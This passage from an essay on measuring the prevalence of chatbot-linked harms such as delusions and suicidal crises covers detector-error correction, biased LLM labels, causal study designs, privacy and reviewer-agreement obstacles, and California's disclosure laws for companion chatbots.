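If the detector flags 1% of user-weeks, and reviewers find that this is 0.93 percentage points too high on average, the estimate is 0.07%. The detector can be very inaccurate without biasing the estimate, because the calculation subtracts the average error that reviewers find.

For rare harms, though, the method helps little. With 5,000 random reviews and the raw flags from the example, the standard error is about 1,380 cases, compared with 374 if the team ignores the detector. The 9,440 false alarms far outnumber the 700 cases, and the team has to use the sample to estimate how much to subtract for them. A refinement called PPI++ scales the predictions to minimise the variance. Here it would multiply each flag by about 0.056, giving a standard error of 366, only 2% better than without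 the detector.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) separates the gains from two uses of a model's scores, choosing what people review and improving the estimate itself. In this example, nearly all of the benefit comes from choosing whom to review. Using the scores in the estimate helps more when the outcome is common. If 20% of users showed some problem and the detector had 90% sensitivity and specificity, PPI++ would be worth about as much as doubling the number of reviews.

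Recent studies give several reasons not to replace the clinicians with a language model, even a good one. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) applied a model to 2,977 British police incident logs. The model put 17.3% of them in an "uncertain" category, but the estimate fell to 5.7% after adjustment for human reviewers' findings.

Labeling errors can also follow a pattern, which is worse than their merely being frequent. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models' labels with those of human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku labeled 12% of non-toxic comments as toxic when they contained no words like "you", and 51% when they contained four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Replies deeper in a thread address other people more often, so Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage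 points with each level of replies, while the human raters' labels showed it falling slightly.

Yue and Vance didn't find this bias in dialogues with chatbots. But a detector for delusions might have a different bias, such as a tendency to flag religious language. If religious language were more common in long conversations, researchers would wrongly conclude that long conversations were more dangerous.

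High agreement with people doesn't rule this out. Yue and Vance prove that labels from a model with a Cohen's kappa of 0.9 could still show anything from a clear fall in toxicity to a clear rise. The textbook correction for error rates made Haiku's false trend more than twice as steep, because it assumes the model makes mistakes equally often everywhere.

Having several models label each conversation, or one model label it several times, doesn't solve the problem either. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that such labels can't determine a prevalence without assumptions about the error rates, since different models and prompts may make the same mistakes. If they all mistake prayer for delusion, for example, they will agree on the wrong label.

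### From a rate to a cause

The four steps estimate how many people show a harm, but not how many of them would have been well without the chatbot. Three additions to the design could help estimate that second number.

The cheapest option is a comparison group from the same user list. For each confirmed case, the team selects several users who showed no sign of the harm that week and matches them to the case on date, model and number of messages. Epidemiologists call this a nested case–control study.

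Suppose 60% of cases and 30% of controls had the chatbot's long-term memory switched on. An ordinary case–control study would give only an odds ratio of 3.5. Here the team also knows how many users each control represents, so it can calculate the rate in each group. With 700 cases per million user-weeks overall, the rate is 0.14% per user-week with memory on and 0.04% with it off. If the team matched controls to cases on volume, it would have to weight the controls to correct for the matching.

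This still doesn't show that memory causes delusions, because people who want a lasting relationship with a chatbot may be more likely to switch memory on. The team should at least check whether memory was on in the weeks before the first sign of delusion, because after that the illness may have changed how the person uses the chatbot.

Researchers can measure what happens outside the chat by following up with users who consent. Morrin and colleagues suggest asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider counterevidence and how strongly they want to continue, and then tracking their sleep and behaviour. They also propose that clinicians report suspected cases, invite those patients to donate transcripts and link the transcripts to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

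That would produce much better case histories but no rate for all users. To estimate that rate, the team could invite a random sample of all users, flagged and unflagged. Some will refuse, and users who were harmed may be more or less likely to do so. Unlike researchers with a panel of volunteers, the company already has a detector score for everyone who refuses. If 10% of high-scoring users agree and 20% of low-scoring users do, the team can weight the responses to correct for that difference, but it can't correct for differences between those who agree and those who refuse at the same score.

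Linkage needs a very large sample. At the background rate of 26.6 new psychotic disorders per 100,000 person-years, a sample of 5,000 people would have about one case a year. Detecting a 20% increase would take about 1.6 million person-years in each of two groups. Only a national health register could realistically provide that, and the groups would still differ in ways other than chatbot use.

The third addition is a staggered release. When a company changes its model, it gives the new version to randomly chosen users first and compares them with users who still have the old one during the same weeks. News stories and seasons then affect both groups equally, and any difference beyond chance is due to the new version. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) is about using language models in a similar way, to measure prevalence across A/B experiments, which compare product versions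 on randomly chosen users.

Comparing the number of flags in each group is unreliable. In the running example, a new model that halved the harm would remove 280 true flags out of 10,000. A 3% drop in false alarms would remove about as many, and a change in writing style could easily cause that drop. So clinicians would have to review samples from both groups. With a million user-weeks per group and three score bands, they would need about 9,000 reviews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the harm had halved.

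| Addition | What it can identify | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls from the user list | Which features of use go with harm, and the rate with and without each | Whether the feature causes the harm |
| Follow-up or health records | How often serious outcomes occur | Whether they would have happened anyway |
| Staggered release | Whether a new version causes more or less harm than the old one | The effect of using a chatbot at all, and effects slower than the release |

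The self-controlled designs from vaccine research could add some evidence about harms that start suddenly. None of these methods can estimate the total number of cases that chatbots cause, because that would require a comparison with people who don't use chatbots.

### Obstacles

Privacy is the most serious objection. Clinicians would read the private conversations of people who never volunteered, and Anthropic's rules kept anyone from reading the random sample in its own study. Morrin and colleagues recommend safeguards for linked data that would also suit a clinical review, including separating names from records, using secure research environments and strictly limiting access. A company could also ask for consent, though this would introduce some selection bias. If cases in the flagged group agreed to a review half as often as other flagged users, the estimate for that group would fall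 from 560 to about 290. A sensitivity analysis could show how much the estimate changes with such differences in consent.

Clinicians also disagree with each other. The raters of the support group's reports reached a kappa of only 0.52 for delusions. If a clinician wrongly sees a delusion in one of every 1,000 unflagged user-weeks, the estimate will include about 990 false cases, more than the true total of 700.

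A second clinician should therefore review every apparent case without knowing its score or the first verdict. If two clinicians each independently make that mistake once in 1,000 times, the 990 false cases shrink to about one. Their mistakes won't be fully independent, because an ambiguous message can mislead both, so the team should also publish the rate under a stricter and a looser definition. Pinterest checks its model against the majority of three human labels before it starts publishing a metric.

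Reviewers who find someone in a suicidal crisis need to do more than record it. California's new law on chatbots and children, known as Adam's Law, already sets a minimum response. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from July 2027 a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

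A study could extend this to adults. A separate team would hold the key that links records to accounts, and clinicians would ask that team to intervene. Reviews would have to happen within days, because an alert six months later would come too late to help. Intervening doesn't bias the rate for a week that has already ended, but it could reduce later harm among the people reviewed, so a follow-up study should record who received help.

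The company controls the data and has an interest in a low rate. An outside auditor could limit its ability to bias the result by choosing the random numbers for the draw after the company has fixed its user list and detector. The auditor would also check the length of the list against the company's published user count, and the contract would require publication whatever the result. This design requires the company's cooperation, and statistical adjustment cannot substitute for it.

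If the review takes six months, the rate may describe a model that has since been replaced. Repeating the study every quarter and reporting a separate rate for each model version would help, although splitting 5,000 reviews evenly among four versions doubles the relative error of each rate. Because the detector also changes, the team should keep a fixed set of reviewed conversations and run every new detector on it, so that it doesn't mistake a better detector for a change in harm.

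### What companies must disclose now

*Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) creates a reporting duty for "companion chatbots", but the reports may not provide a rate. The bill defines these chatbots as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps.

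From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post data from these reports online.

These referral counts won't yield a rate of harm. A million referrals could mean a million people who each saw one, or 20,000 people who each saw 50. The law doesn't require companies to report how many users they have, or specify whether the count should include users outside California. A referral also shows only that the company's detector was triggered. If a company makes its detector more sensitive, its count will rise even though its users are no worse off, and a company that misses most crises will report a misleadingly low number. The counts also leave out delusions and dependence.

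To turn the count into a rate, a company would also need to publish the number of different people who received a referral, the number of active users in the same period, and the detector's error rates from a reviewed random sample. But the law allows only the listed items in the report, so the company would have to publish these figures somewhere else.

Adam's Law, signed in September 2026, adds more duties but still doesn't provide a rate of harm. Larger operators whose chatbots are open to children must have an independent audit by 2029, but the auditors will check compliance with the law rather than count how many children come to harm. Any full report sent to the attorney general stays confidential, and the public gets a high-level summary. An earlier version of the bill would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised and aggregated audit data, according to the Assembly Committee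 on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), but the enacted text doesn't include this.

The law will also create new collections of cases. By 2028 the attorney general must set up a public channel for complaints about companion chatbots, though these complaints will have the same limits as other voluntary reports. A company that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records could be very valuable to investigators, but they contain only known cases, so researchers would still need controls.

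Many companies will soon need one part of this design, a detector for at least one of the harms. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that all 12 laws require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. Companies covered by these laws could estimate their detector's error rates, and the true rate of such expressions, by having clinicians review random samples of flagged and unflagged users.

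### What a published rate should state

- The outcome, defined precisely enough for another team to apply it, and whether it is a sign of distress, a bad reply, a harmful outcome or an outcome that the chatbot caused.
- The unit and the period, with the number of affected people as well as affected messages or conversations.
- The target population, its size, and who is missing from the user list.
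- How the team drew its sample, including the inclusion probabilities and the cutoff for intensive users.
- How many flagged and unflagged users people reviewed, how many cases they found in each group, and how often the reviewers agreed.
- A 95% interval that allows for the detector's errors as well as chance.
- How many people refused to take part, and how the rate changes if harmed people refused more or less often than others.
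- Which model versions people were using, and any change to the detector since the last published figure.
- For a claim about cause, the comparison group and the background rate.
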